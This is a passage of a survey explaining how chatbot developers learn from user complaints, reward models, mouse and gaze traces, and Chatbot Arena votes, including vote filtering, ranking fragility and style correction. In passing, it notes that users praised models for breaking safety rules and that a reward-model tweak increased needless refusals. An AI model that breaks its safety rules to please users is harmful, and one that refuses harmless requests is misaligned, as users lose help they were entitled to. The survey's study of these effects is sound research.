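GPT-4's own choices produced about 80% of the gain for Phi 3 and LLaMA 3, and more than 100% of it for Qwen 2. The small remaining advantage for Phi 3 and LLaMA 3 could come from the users' feedback or from WildChat's prompts, which real users wrote.

WildFeedback did better on its own test set, where LLaMA 3 trained on it beat the version trained on the comparison data 45.5% to 38.8%. Its win rate rose to 50.8% when GPT-4 judged with the checklist. But GPT-4 had written both the checklist and the training answers. GPT-4's judgments also matched people's on only 57% of such comparisons, though people agreed with each other on only 63%.

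### Gains on short questions and losses on long ones

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content of a complaint helps. They used WildChat and LMSYS, a set of conversation logs from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini picked out user replies that contained negative feedback, then rewrote the answers that had prompted them. It rewrote each answer twice, once using only the user's original message and once using the old answer and the complaint as well. For comparison, it also rewrote answers from random conversations, using only the user's original message.

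The researchers trained two small models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, on 20,000 conversations of each kind. They repeated each training run five times and had GPT-4 score the models' answers on two tests, MT-Bench and WildBench. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions that people wrote for the test, with an average length of 92 tokens (word fragments). WildBench has requests from real users, with an average length of 499 tokens, and the researchers used 500 of these requests.

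| Model and logs | MT-Bench, random conversations | MT-Bench, complaints used | WildBench, random conversations | WildBench, complaints used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.37 | 6.68 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.19 | 6.86 | 28.7 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 6.02 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.96 | 6.32 | 56.2 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints raised the MT-Bench score in three of the four cases and lowered the WildBench score in all four. Vicuna's WildBench score ended up below the 26.0 it had before this training. Rewriting the disappointing answers from scratch did no better on WildBench than rewriting random ones, so knowing where a model had failed didn't help there.

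Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already clear and detailed. A model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes may follow such requests less closely. A model trained on the vegan pasta pair would learn to make such guesses.

Poor detection is another possible cause. The researchers labelled 108 conversations by hand and compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with their own. Only about 30% of the messages it labelled negative were negative by the researchers' labels. It did better on the easier task of detecting any kind of feedback, where about 61% of the messages it flagged contained some. If it did as badly on the training data, a large share of the 20,000 "complaints" were not complaints, and rewriting an answer to address a complaint nobody made could easily make the answer worse.

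Praise was also a flawed signal. In LMSYS, people often praised a model for breaking its safety rules, and the prompts that led to praise were vaguer and less demanding than average. The researchers also tried KTO, which trains on single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. They marked answers that drew praise as good and answers that drew complaints as bad. Vicuna's MT-Bench score barely changed, and its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with LMSYS and to 24.3 with WildChat. Mistral improved on MT-Bench with both sets of logs, but improved substantially on WildBench only with WildChat.

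Finally, the researchers used a reward model to compare the rewritten answers directly. Answers that drew on the complaint beat answers written from scratch only 48% of the time on LMSYS and 44% on WildChat, even when the model's input included the complaint. When the input left it out, they won 19% and 9% of the time.

### Whether AI judges recognise a corrected answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that feedback does improve answers and that AI judges fail to detect the improvement. To test this on answers with known faults, they took 500 difficult prompts, mostly on coding, mathematics and logic, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini-3-Flash then produced four faulty versions of each answer, each with a different kind of error, for a total of 2,000. One kind left out a crucial detail, so that, for example, a database command meant to delete inactive users would delete every user.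 Gemini also wrote a short, casual complaint explaining how to fix each error.

Gemini-3-Flash and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then each revised every faulty answer twice, once with the complaint and once without. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs, after filtering out personal ones like the vegan request.

A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, first checked whether each revision had dealt with the complaint, then compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not, so the model should always have chosen the one made with feedback.

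| Errors and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge chose the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% of 205 |
| Planted errors, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% | 80.8% | 80.8% of 574 |
| Real complaints, Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% of 215 |
| Real complaints, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% of 274 |

For Qwen3-8B on planted errors, the paper's main text reports a gain from 42.7% to 77.9%, while its tables report a gain from 49.2% to 80.8%. Both gains are large.

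When the faulty answer differed from the original only in these errors, the judge chose the original at least 96% of the time. It was less reliable when the two answers also differed in other ways. Revisions made without feedback had more changes to tone and formatting, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues think the judge preferred them because of this polish.

They also suspect that a model judges badly on problems it can't fix by itself. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without help, and 72.2% of the time for errors it had fixed only with feedback.

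Telling the model only that it was wrong, which is about as much as a thumbs-down conveys, raised the share of planted errors it fixed by roughly 3 percentage points for Gemini-3-Flash and 10 for Qwen3-8B.

These results address only part of what Liu and colleagues found. They are strong evidence that a specific, correct complaint helps a model repair an answer, and that an AI judge can miss the repair. For planted errors, human reviewers mostly agreed with the AI's judgments of what had been fixed, with an agreement score of 0.81. This makes the reward model's low scores for the rewritten answers much less convincing.

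The evidence from real complaints is weaker. Human agreement with the AI's verdicts was only 0.24, on 63 examples, so some of the 215 and 274 cases in the table probably don't belong there. The AI checker also saw the complaint, so it could count a revision as fixed because it did what a mistaken user asked. The researchers didn't have people compare the pairs of revisions because the answers were too long and technical.

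Another difference between the two experiments is that Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave the model the faulty answer in both conditions, while the from-scratch answers in the earlier study came from a model that hadn't seen it. Reading a bad answer may itself lead to a worse rewrite. The earlier study also kept personal complaints in its data.

Most importantly, Don-Yehiya and colleagues did not train any models. They expect their findings to carry over to training, but the losses on WildBench remain unexplained. GPT-4 did the scoring, and bias in its judgments could have caused some of the losses, since judges may do worst on hard questions. But GPT-4 also scored MT-Bench, where it usually favored the models trained on complaints. A better test would be to train models on complaints that apply to everyone, then score them on tasks with checkable answers, such as writing programs that can be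 tested.

### Training a reward model on users' replies

Developers can avoid rewritten answers by training a reward model to predict how users will react. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) did this with WildChat in *WILDREWARD*. They first had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, sort 10,000 follow-up messages. It classified 82% as having no clear feedback, 17% as negative and 1% as positive.

These proportions depend heavily on what counts as feedback. Liu and colleagues labelled 34 WildChat conversations by hand and found feedback in 30 of the users' second messages. The sample is tiny, and they used a broader definition, which included rephrasing a request and asking for missing information.

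Peng and colleagues sorted the messages into five levels: explicit rejection, correcting an error, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. A relevant follow-up question can count as positive engagement, on the theory that interested users keep talking. The other scheme counts a follow-up as negative if it asks for something the answer left out. Asking "What if I don't have an oven?" after getting a recipe could therefore count as positive in one dataset and negative in the other.

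The researchers relabelled a neutral message as positive if it closely resembled a positive message within two turns of it. This added about 12,310 positive labels, an increase of 29%. They checked the idea on only 20 examples, 90% of which supported it. They also corrected 572 labels where users had complained when the model rightly refused a dangerous request. After dropping the remaining neutral messages, they had about 186,000 labelled answers.

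Each label rates a single answer on an ordered scale, whereas the Bradley–Terry model compares pairs of answers, so it doesn't apply directly. The reward model estimates the probabilities that an answer belongs above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3 of the four remaining levels. The answer's score is one plus the sum of these probabilities. If they are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6, which falls between a corrected error and positive engagement. Because each answer gets its own score, no AI has to write a second answer for comparison.

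The larger of two versions, with 8 billion parameters, did well on some standard tests and less well on others. For each test, the table compares it with the best of eight conventional reward models. Two of those eight have about 70 billion parameters.

| Test | WildReward-8B | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Hard, where style can mislead | 69.7% | 62.8% |
| PPE Correctness, picking factually correct answers | 65.6% | 64.4% |
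| PPE Human, predicting people's choices | 62.5% | 64.6% |
| JudgeBench | 66.0% | 70.2% |
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 95.1% |

Peng and colleagues attribute the model's lead on RM-Bench Hard to users who complain about long, wrong answers. This would be an advantage over paid raters who reward length, but the researchers don't test the explanation. The model was slightly worse than the best conventional model at predicting which answers people prefer.

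More users also helped. Among datasets of equal size, those with ten times as many different users produced better reward models.

The 572 corrected refusals made up only about 0.3% of the data but had a surprisingly large effect. Without them, the smaller version's accuracy at preferring a proper refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%, while its accuracy at preferring a helpful answer to a harmless request rose from 72.0% to 97.0%. The correction therefore made the reward model much better at recognising dangerous requests, but also noticeably more inclined to favor needless refusals. Since so few labels can change the model this much, any errors the filter missed could also matter a great deal.

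The researchers report that using the reward model in further training improved a chatbot's mathematics, instruction following and creative writing. Unlike WildFeedback, the reward model learns from answers that users read, but an AI still has to interpret each reply. *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs* (2026) describes a system that also relies on an AI's interpretation. A model turns users' replies into written rules, with instructions to ignore small talk, new questions and praise that contains no suggestion.

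### Mouse and gaze traces

Most users write no feedback, but nearly all move a mouse or look at the screen. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether mouse and eye movements reveal which answer a person prefers. They hired 83 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and kept data from 59 of them after quality checks.

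Each worker chose a topic, asked a chatbot at least three questions about it and rated the answers. In about half of the tasks, two models answered side by side and the worker picked the better answer. The website recorded the mouse position about ten times a second and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

Reward models that used only the text predicted the workers' choices about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding features from the mouse and gaze data, such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far they read, raised this to 64%. The researchers then used the predictions to train eight language models. Answer quality improved nearly three times as much as with a text-only reward model (0.35 versus 0.12).

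The mouse data mattered more than the gaze data, mainly because people have to scroll through long answers. With short answers, the mouse often sits still while the eyes move, so gaze data becomes more useful.

The 64% may be too high. Chang and colleagues used all of their data to choose the 50 most useful features before splitting it to measure accuracy, so the test cases influenced the choice. They also split the data by question, so the same worker could appear in both the training and test data, and 27 people did 80% of the tasks. The program may have partly learned how those people behave, although including the identities of the most active workers as an input didn't help.

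Even if the nine-point gain is real, it might not appear among product users. The workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each conversation and rate every answer before continuing, so they had reason to read and compare. A product user usually sees one answer, and may skim it, copy a line and leave. A user who lingers could be interested in the answer or confused by it. The workers also picked topics from a list, so they probably cared less about the answers than people with a problem to solve.

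Collecting this data also raises privacy concerns. The workers agreed to the tracking and knew their webcams were on. A website can record mouse movements without a camera, and many visitors would never notice. Someone who chose not to click a thumbs-down button would still be giving feedback.

Conversation logs carry similar risks, because people tell chatbots about their work, health and relationships. WildChat's creators used software to remove names, phone numbers and email addresses, and replaced IP addresses with scrambled codes. Shi and colleagues warn that these codes, combined with browser details, could still let researchers link conversations from the same person. But they also needed such links to keep the users in their test set out of the training data, and Peng and colleagues needed them to count how many people had contributed.

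## Finding and removing unreliable votes

A public voting system will collect some unreliable votes. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) divides them into three kinds. Apathetic votes come from people who don't care about the result and click more or less at random. Adversarial votes come from people trying to raise a particular model's rank. Arbitrary votes are sincere, but the prompt is so open-ended that either choice would be reasonable.

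Apathetic votes are label noise. Adversarial votes act like rater bias because they always skew the results in the same direction. Arbitrary votes often reflect taste, so a developer may want to keep them.

### The effect of a few bad votes

Zhao and colleagues simulated apathetic and adversarial voting using a public set of about 55,000 Chatbot Arena votes on 64 models. They assumed that the ranking from these votes was correct, changed a share of the votes, and recalculated the ranking. The table shows the results for the three models they followed.

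| Model | Original place | 5% random votes | 10% random votes | 10% adversarial votes for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 21 | 20 | 21 | 17 |
| Llama-2-13b | 39 | 41 | 34 | 28 |
| Mistral-7b | 36 | 38 | 41 | 29 |

Making 10% of the votes random moved two of the three models five places, one up and the other down. Llama-2-13b fell two places with 5% random votes but rose five with 10%, so these moves look more like chance than a consistent effect. Random clicking wouldn't reorder the models if there were enough votes, but the average model in this dataset had only about 1,800 comparisons, and models in the middle of a long ranking can have nearly equal scores. Nobody knows what share of real votes are random, and the original votes presumably already included some.

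The adversarial votes raised all three models in the rankings. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) also found that such rankings are vulnerable to manipulation if the site lacks bot protection and other defences. Several of Chatbot Arena's creators worked on the paper.

By 2024, Chatbot Arena used bot detection, limited how many votes each internet address could cast per day, and removed excess copies of the most common prompts. Zhao and colleagues argue that these measures target bots more than careless people. The bot detection also failed to stop a batch of automated test votes they sent in October 2024. Besides logins and vote caps, they suggest reputation systems, which judge users by their record, and asking voters for a short written reason. Having to give a reason might make apathetic users think harder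 or skip the vote, but it would also put off some sincere users.

### Sincere disagreement on open-ended prompts

Zhao and colleagues studied arbitrary votes by recruiting four computer science undergraduates who cared about the work. The students had unlimited time and could ask for clarification. The prompts were open-ended questions such as "How can the education system be improved?" The students judged four models' answers on thesis, organisation, reasoning, range of perspectives and writing style.

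The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

As with the agreement scores in the previous section, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study reports 20 scores, one for each of five qualities in each of four pairs of models. If the printed values are percentages, as they appear to be, the scores ranged from −0.12 to 0.27 and averaged about 0.06. Agreement was low even for GPT-3.5 against GPT-4o, although GPT-4o was much stronger.

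Raw agreement rates can hide this problem. The two experts who rechecked Chatbot Arena's votes agreed on 79.4% of the comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but both chose GPT-4-Turbo so often that they would have agreed on about 76% if they had chosen independently. Ignoring ties, that gives a kappa of only about 0.16.

A developer who removed raters for disagreeing would lose many careful raters. Zhao and colleagues argue that even arbitrary votes contain useful information, because votes should split about evenly if two models answer most everyday questions equally well. They suggest giving more weight to prompts on which the models differ in quality, though the resulting ranking would reflect everyday use less accurately.

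They also suggest comparing users' overall rankings of models instead of their individual votes. Two sincere people may disagree about one essay, but they should mostly agree that a strong model beats a weak one over many prompts. Someone clicking at random would show no such pattern. The comparison needs many votes from each person, though, and Chatbot Arena's visitors averaged fewer than three conversations each.

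### Chatbot Arena's test for unusual voters

Chiang and colleagues published a test that compares each voter's choices with past votes on the same pairs of models. For each pair, the site codes a win for one model as 1 and a win for the other as 0. Each new vote then gets a p-value:

p = (1 + past votes with the same code or a higher one) / (1 + all past votes on the pair)

Suppose the model coded 1 has won 199 of 999 past votes. A new vote for it has a p-value of 200/1,000, or 0.2. A low p-value means few earlier voters made the same choice.

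One surprising vote means little, so the test combines all of a voter's p-values into a single score, using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in the 1920s. After j votes, the score is

M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

Each vote with a p-value of 0.2 adds 3.22 to the score. The test compares the score with a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom, which is the distribution the score would follow by chance if the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

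The site checks each voter at five randomly chosen points between the first vote and the hundredth, so that voters can't behave well only when they are checked. Each extra check adds another chance of flagging a normal voter by mistake, so the site divides the total allowed false-alarm rate equally among the five. At the 0.1 level, the total is 10%, so each check uses a 2% threshold.

Now suppose a voter always backs the model that usually wins 20% of the time.

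| Votes so far | Voter's score | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32.2 | 35.0 |
| 14 | 45.1 | 45.4 |
| 15 | 48.3 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 64.4 | 60.4 |

The voter's score passes the threshold at the 15th vote, but the test flags the voter only if a check happens then or later. If the voter stops after 20 votes, there is about a 27% chance that one of the five checks falls between the 15th vote and the 20th. The test will almost certainly flag a voter who continues to 100 votes.

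The test also needs many votes to detect unusual voting. A typical voter would choose this model ten times in a row only about once in ten million attempts, yet ten such votes don't reach the threshold. Fisher's method assumes that p-values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, but a two-way vote on this pair can produce only 0.2 or 1. The test therefore overestimates the probability of the ten votes' score, 32.2, at about 4%, which is too high to count as unusual.

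The formula also detects unusual voting in only one direction. Every vote coded 0 has a p-value of 1 and adds nothing to the score. If the site had coded the same unpopular model as 0, its loyal supporter would score zero however often they voted. Running the test a second time with the codes swapped would fix this.

Random clickers are even harder to catch. On this pair, a random clicker would give about half of their votes to the unpopular model and score 32 on average after 20 votes, below the threshold of 60. On an evenly matched pair, the average would be only 14. The test is better at finding people who persistently vote for losing models than people who vote at random.

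### How well the test worked

Chiang and colleagues tried the test on 50 users. They chose 25 anomalous users by hand, looking for repetitive or meaningless prompts, such as "hi" sent 100 times. They picked 25 normal users at random from those with at least 50 votes and checked that their prompts looked ordinary. The results at the 0.1 level were as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
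| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The test flagged 14 users, of whom 13 (93%) were anomalous. But it found only 13 of the 25 anomalous users (52%). Chiang and colleagues explain that the users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. They report a "90% true positive" rate, which appears to refer to the 93%. A true positive rate normally means the share of anomalous users that a test finds, which here is 52%.

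The 93% also depends on half of the test group being anomalous. Suppose only 50 of every 1,000 users on the site are anomalous. At the same rates, the test would flag 26 of them and 38 of the 950 normal users, so most of the flagged users would be normal. The real figure could be better or worse, because the 4% false alarm rate comes from a single wrongly flagged person.

The researchers also identified anomalous users by what they typed, not by how they voted. Someone who sends "hi" to every model may still have a sincere opinion about the greetings. Conversely, the test might flag someone who writes sensible prompts but always prefers brief answers, because they could keep choosing models that most voters reject. Like the label-checking program Cleanlab, the test would miss a bias that most voters share.

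### Filters based on agreement

When several people label the same items, a developer can measure how often each rater agrees with the others and drop those who agree least. For example, the developer might keep a rater who agrees with the others 85% of the time and drop one who agrees 52% of the time.

When preferences come from users, a developer usually can't check a vote against other people's votes on the same answers, because each user writes a different prompt and is the only person to judge the answers to it. Chiang and colleagues instead compare votes on the same pair of models, although the prompts differ. A developer could also hire people to judge a sample of users' comparisons again, but those people wouldn't know what each user wanted.

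Simple agreement counts every rater equally. Dawid and Skene (1979) published a better method, which estimates the correct labels and each rater's reliability at the same time. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the foundation for many later methods.

The Dawid–Skene method gives each rater a table called a confusion matrix. If raters choose between a left and a right answer, the matrix records how often a rater picks left when the left answer is truly better, and how often they pick left when the right answer is. According to *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), the method assumes that every item has one true label, that each rater behaves consistently, and that raters make mistakes independently of each other.

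At the start, nobody knows the true labels or the matrices. The method usually begins with a majority vote as a rough guess, then alternates between two steps, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets out:

1. Use the current estimate of each rater's reliability to calculate how likely each possible label is to be the true one.
2. Use those probabilities to update each rater's confusion matrix and the overall frequency of each label.

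Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The first prefers answer A, and the other two prefer answer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that A is better are

(0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6) = 4 to 1

The method gives A an 80% chance of being better, although B won the majority vote. In the second step, this item counts as 0.8 of a correct answer for the first rater and 0.2 for each of the others. The method repeats the two steps over all the items until the estimates stop changing.

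This works well when raters have different faults. If one person always clicks the left answer, their votes carry no information about which answer is better, so the method gives their votes no weight. If another person has confused the two buttons and is wrong 90% of the time, the method learns to reverse their votes.

A developer can also use the results to remove raters whose quality score is below a chosen cutoff. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes the usual score as the rater's chance of giving the correct label, averaged over the possible labels.

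### Why these filters can remove the wrong people

Suppose five people compare answers for accuracy. Three always choose the longer answer, and two always choose the more accurate one. In half of the pairs, the longer answer is also more accurate, so everyone agrees. In the other half, the longer answer wins by three votes to two.

Suppose three of five raters always choose the longer answer, and the other two judge carefully. The Dawid–Skene method starts from the majority vote, so it treats the longer answer as correct every time. The three biased raters get the maximum quality score of 1. The two careful raters choose the longer answer only half of the time, so they score 0.5, the same as people clicking at random. A developer who drops everyone below 0.6 would keep only the biased raters. The method fails here because it assumes that raters' mistakes are independent, and these three raters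 make the same mistakes.

If most raters like detailed answers and a few like short ones, a method that estimates one true label for each comparison will treat the few as unreliable, even though nobody is mistaken. Removing them exaggerates the majority's preference, and a reward model trained on the filtered labels would learn the exaggerated version. For example, if 80 people prefer A and 20 prefer B, and a filter removes half of the B voters, A's win rate rises from 80% to 89%, and its lead over B in Bradley–Terry score rises from 1.39 to 2.08.

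Fleisig and colleagues tested three agreement-based filters on data that included known spammers, meaning people who had failed a combination of quality checks. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered suited the test. In the first, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, rated 350 items for harmful language. In the second, 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 40 of them spammers, answered 16 questions about their own opinions.

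A filter that removes nobody correctly classifies 85% of the people in the first dataset and 81% in the second, because most people aren't spammers. Removing people improves on this only if more than half of those removed are spammers. In the worker survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. In the harmful-language data, two of the three filters did slightly better when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best when they removed around 2–4%.

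Removing more than about 5% of raters generally moved the average labels further from those of the genuine raters. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5%, even though spammers made up 15% of one dataset and 19% of the other.

The filters worked poorly partly because they were designed to catch spammers who answer at random. Most spammers' labels looked similar to everyone else's, and the spammers who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. Someone who answers "No" to every question will often agree with other people if "No" is the most common answer. A thoughtful person with unusual opinions may agree less often, and so seem less reliable.

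MACE, one of the filters, handled repeated answers better in the harmful-language data. It estimates how often each rater gives the true answer and what they answer the rest of the time, so it can detect a habit of answering "No". But it still assumes that each item has one true answer.

These datasets contain ratings and survey answers, not choices between two outputs, so the 5% limit may not carry over to preference labels. The worker survey is also an extreme case, because its questions asked for opinions and had no correct answers. But preference labels have the same problem whenever taste matters, as did the safety ratings discussed earlier, where removing inconsistent raters changed some verdicts.

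### Keeping minority tastes

Developers can keep genuine disagreement if they know which group each rater belongs to. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduced a method that works much like MACE but estimates a separate true label for each group, so a rater who disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group still counts as reliable.

They tested it on simulated data with 150 raters, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. There were 500 items with two possible labels, and each item got five labels. The two groups held opposite views on some items and the same view on the rest. They varied the share of disputed items from none to all, and the share of random labels from none to 25%.

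Majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other standard methods recovered the majority's views well, but increasingly got the minority's views wrong as the share of disputed items grew. NUTMEG recovered most of both groups' views. Its estimates of raters' reliability correlated with the true values at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

The simulation suited NUTMEG because everyone in a group had the same opinion and spammers answered at random. Members of real groups disagree more, and Fleisig and colleagues found that real spammers answer less randomly. NUTMEG was also less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had fewer labels from the minority. If 20% of raters were in the minority and each item had five labels, about a third of items would have no label from a minority rater (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%).

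A product would also need to know which groups its users belong to. Age or country may not predict who likes short answers, and many users won't want to give personal details. Ivey and colleagues say developers could group people by their behaviour instead, but users who all click carelessly in the same way might then look like a group with a minority taste.

### When two votes decide the top model

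Filtering matters most when the leading models are close. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top model. Trying every combination would take too long, so their program estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models. It then removes the most influential votes and recalculates the scores to check whether the order has changed.

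| Ranking | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, AI judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench, human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

The top two models on Chatbot Arena were versions of GPT-4 with almost equal scores. In both of the removed votes, one of them had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or lower. Upsets like these strongly affect Bradley–Terry scores because a vote pulls harder on the scores the further its result is from the prediction. If the formula gives a model a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down about 19 times as hard as a win pushes it up (0.95 against 0.05).

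The two votes might have been mistakes, but at least one could have been sincere. In The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick, the study's senior author, suggests that "maybe they mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". GPT-5.1 also judged both choices atypical. However, one of the prompts came from a student who wanted creative C++ projects for a CV. GPT-4 suggested technical projects such as memory allocators and compilers, and the weaker model suggested chatbots and image recognition. A student could sincerely prefer the second list, even though those projects have less to do with C++.

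Removing two carefully chosen votes is also very different from removing two at random. When Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of Chatbot Arena's votes, or about 575, the leader stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. With 0.1% deleted, it stayed on top 97% of the time. An agreement-based filter falls between targeted and random removal, because it isn't designed to change the leader but tends to remove upsets. The choice of filter could therefore decide which of two close models comes first.

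Reporting uncertainty helps only partly. Chatbot Arena can let close models share a place by ranking one below another only when their margins of error don't overlap. Changing which models shared first place then took 29 votes instead of two, still only 0.05% of the total.

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because expert raters judged 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also compares only six models, which leaves more room for clear gaps between them. Its ranking was also fairly stable with an AI judge, so the human experts can't be the whole explanation. The size of the gaps clearly matters, because when the researchers removed every Chatbot Arena comparison involving the second-placed model, it took 38 votes instead of two to change the leader.

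A ranking can be fragile without being biased. The basketball ranking is nearly as fragile as Chatbot Arena's, even though it uses game results instead of raters' votes. In both cases, the top competitors are too close for the data to separate them reliably.

A stable ranking can also be badly biased. In the first section's example, the longer answer had a true win rate of 45%, and 10% of raters always chose it. If 30% did, its recorded win rate would be 61.5%. With 10,000 votes, the developer would have to remove 2,300 of its wins to reach a tie, so the check would show a stable ranking even though the worse answer was ahead.

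## Correcting for style, position and changing standards

Filtering can't fix a bias that most voters share, because those voters look normal to the filter. The alternative is to keep their votes, estimate how strongly length or screen position affects them, and subtract that effect from the scores. Statisticians do this by adding terms to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

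x = (a − b) + s × style difference + p × side

As before, a and b are the two models' scores. The style difference is how much longer or more heavily formatted A's answer is than B's, and side is 1 if A's answer is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. A computer finds the values of a, b, s and p that together best predict the votes.

Suppose two answers are equally good, the style coefficient s is 0.5, and A's answer scores one unit higher on style. If we ignore position, x is 0.5, so A wins 62% of the votes. The ranking uses only a and b, which are equal, so the corrected win rate is 50%.

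The fit can separate style from strength only if each model sometimes gives the less styled response. The table shows three patterns of votes on a pair of models.

| A's win rate when its answer is one unit longer | A's win rate when its answer is one unit shorter | Estimated lead of A | Estimated length coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 38% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 73% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 62% | 62% | 0.5 | 0 |

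If A always wrote the longer answer, the table would have only its first column, and a 62% win rate would fit the first and third rows equally well. The length coefficient would then have to come from votes on other models, which assumes that length has the same effect for every model.

Position is easier to handle, because random placement already cancels most of its effect. But Arena also found that in its converted one-model chats, models from the organisation behind the earlier turns had an advantage, which random placement doesn't cancel. If this advantage turned an even contest into 55 to 45, a company whose models wrote the earlier turns in 40% of those chats would gain about two points of win rate overall (0.4 × 5), while a company whose models did so in 1% would gain almost nothing. In May 2026, Arena added one term for this advantage and another for the preference for the left-hand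 answer in these chats. Both now apply to its text, vision, search and document rankings.

### Arena's style control

*Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group LMSYS, introduced style terms to Chatbot Arena, which the group ran at the time. The four variables were answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

For each style variable, LMSYS divided the difference between the two answers' values by their sum. For answers of 500 and 520 tokens, the result is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while for answers of 20 and 40 tokens it is 20/60, or about 0.33. The second result is larger because 20 extra tokens matter much more to readers in a short reply. LMSYS then rescaled the variables to make their coefficients comparable.

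In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* refitted the model with extra terms for emoji and tone. (LMArena was an earlier name for the company now called Arena.)

| Variable | 2024, formatting only | 2024, length and formatting | 2025, with emoji and tone added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not included | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
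| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Length affects preferences far more than formatting does. One rescaled unit of extra length turns an even contest into about 56 to 44, and two units turn it into 62 to 38. One unit of extra lists gives only 50.8 to 49.2. Lists appear to matter more when the analysis doesn't control for length, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

On Arena's scale, a length coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points. A model whose answers were usually one unit longer than its opponents' would therefore lose roughly that much from the correction, which can be a large drop where many models have similar scores.

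| Model | Original place | Corrected for length | Corrected for formatting | Corrected for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Four of these models shared sixth place before the correction and ranged from fourth to 18th after it. LMSYS presents this as an answer to people who wondered why the small GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. LMSYS also says that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth in the overall ranking. On hard prompts, Llama rose from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose to share first place.

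The choice of control variables also affects the rankings. Correcting for length moved Claude 3 Opus up two places, and correcting for formatting moved it up eight, even though formatting has much smaller coefficients than length when both are included. Someone who wanted to promote a particular model could find a defensible set of controls that helped it.

In the 2025 version, emoji had almost no effect (−0.004). Positive tones helped slightly and neutral or negative ones hurt. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

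Arena still uses style control. According to its *FAQ*, Arena chose the Bradley–Terry model partly because style terms are easy to add to it, and LMArena's open-source ranking code includes them. But the same correction doesn't suit every task. In August 2025, Arena noticed that style had different effects on answers from models that search the web, so it made the ordinary formula the default for that ranking while it investigated why.

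### When length is part of the answer

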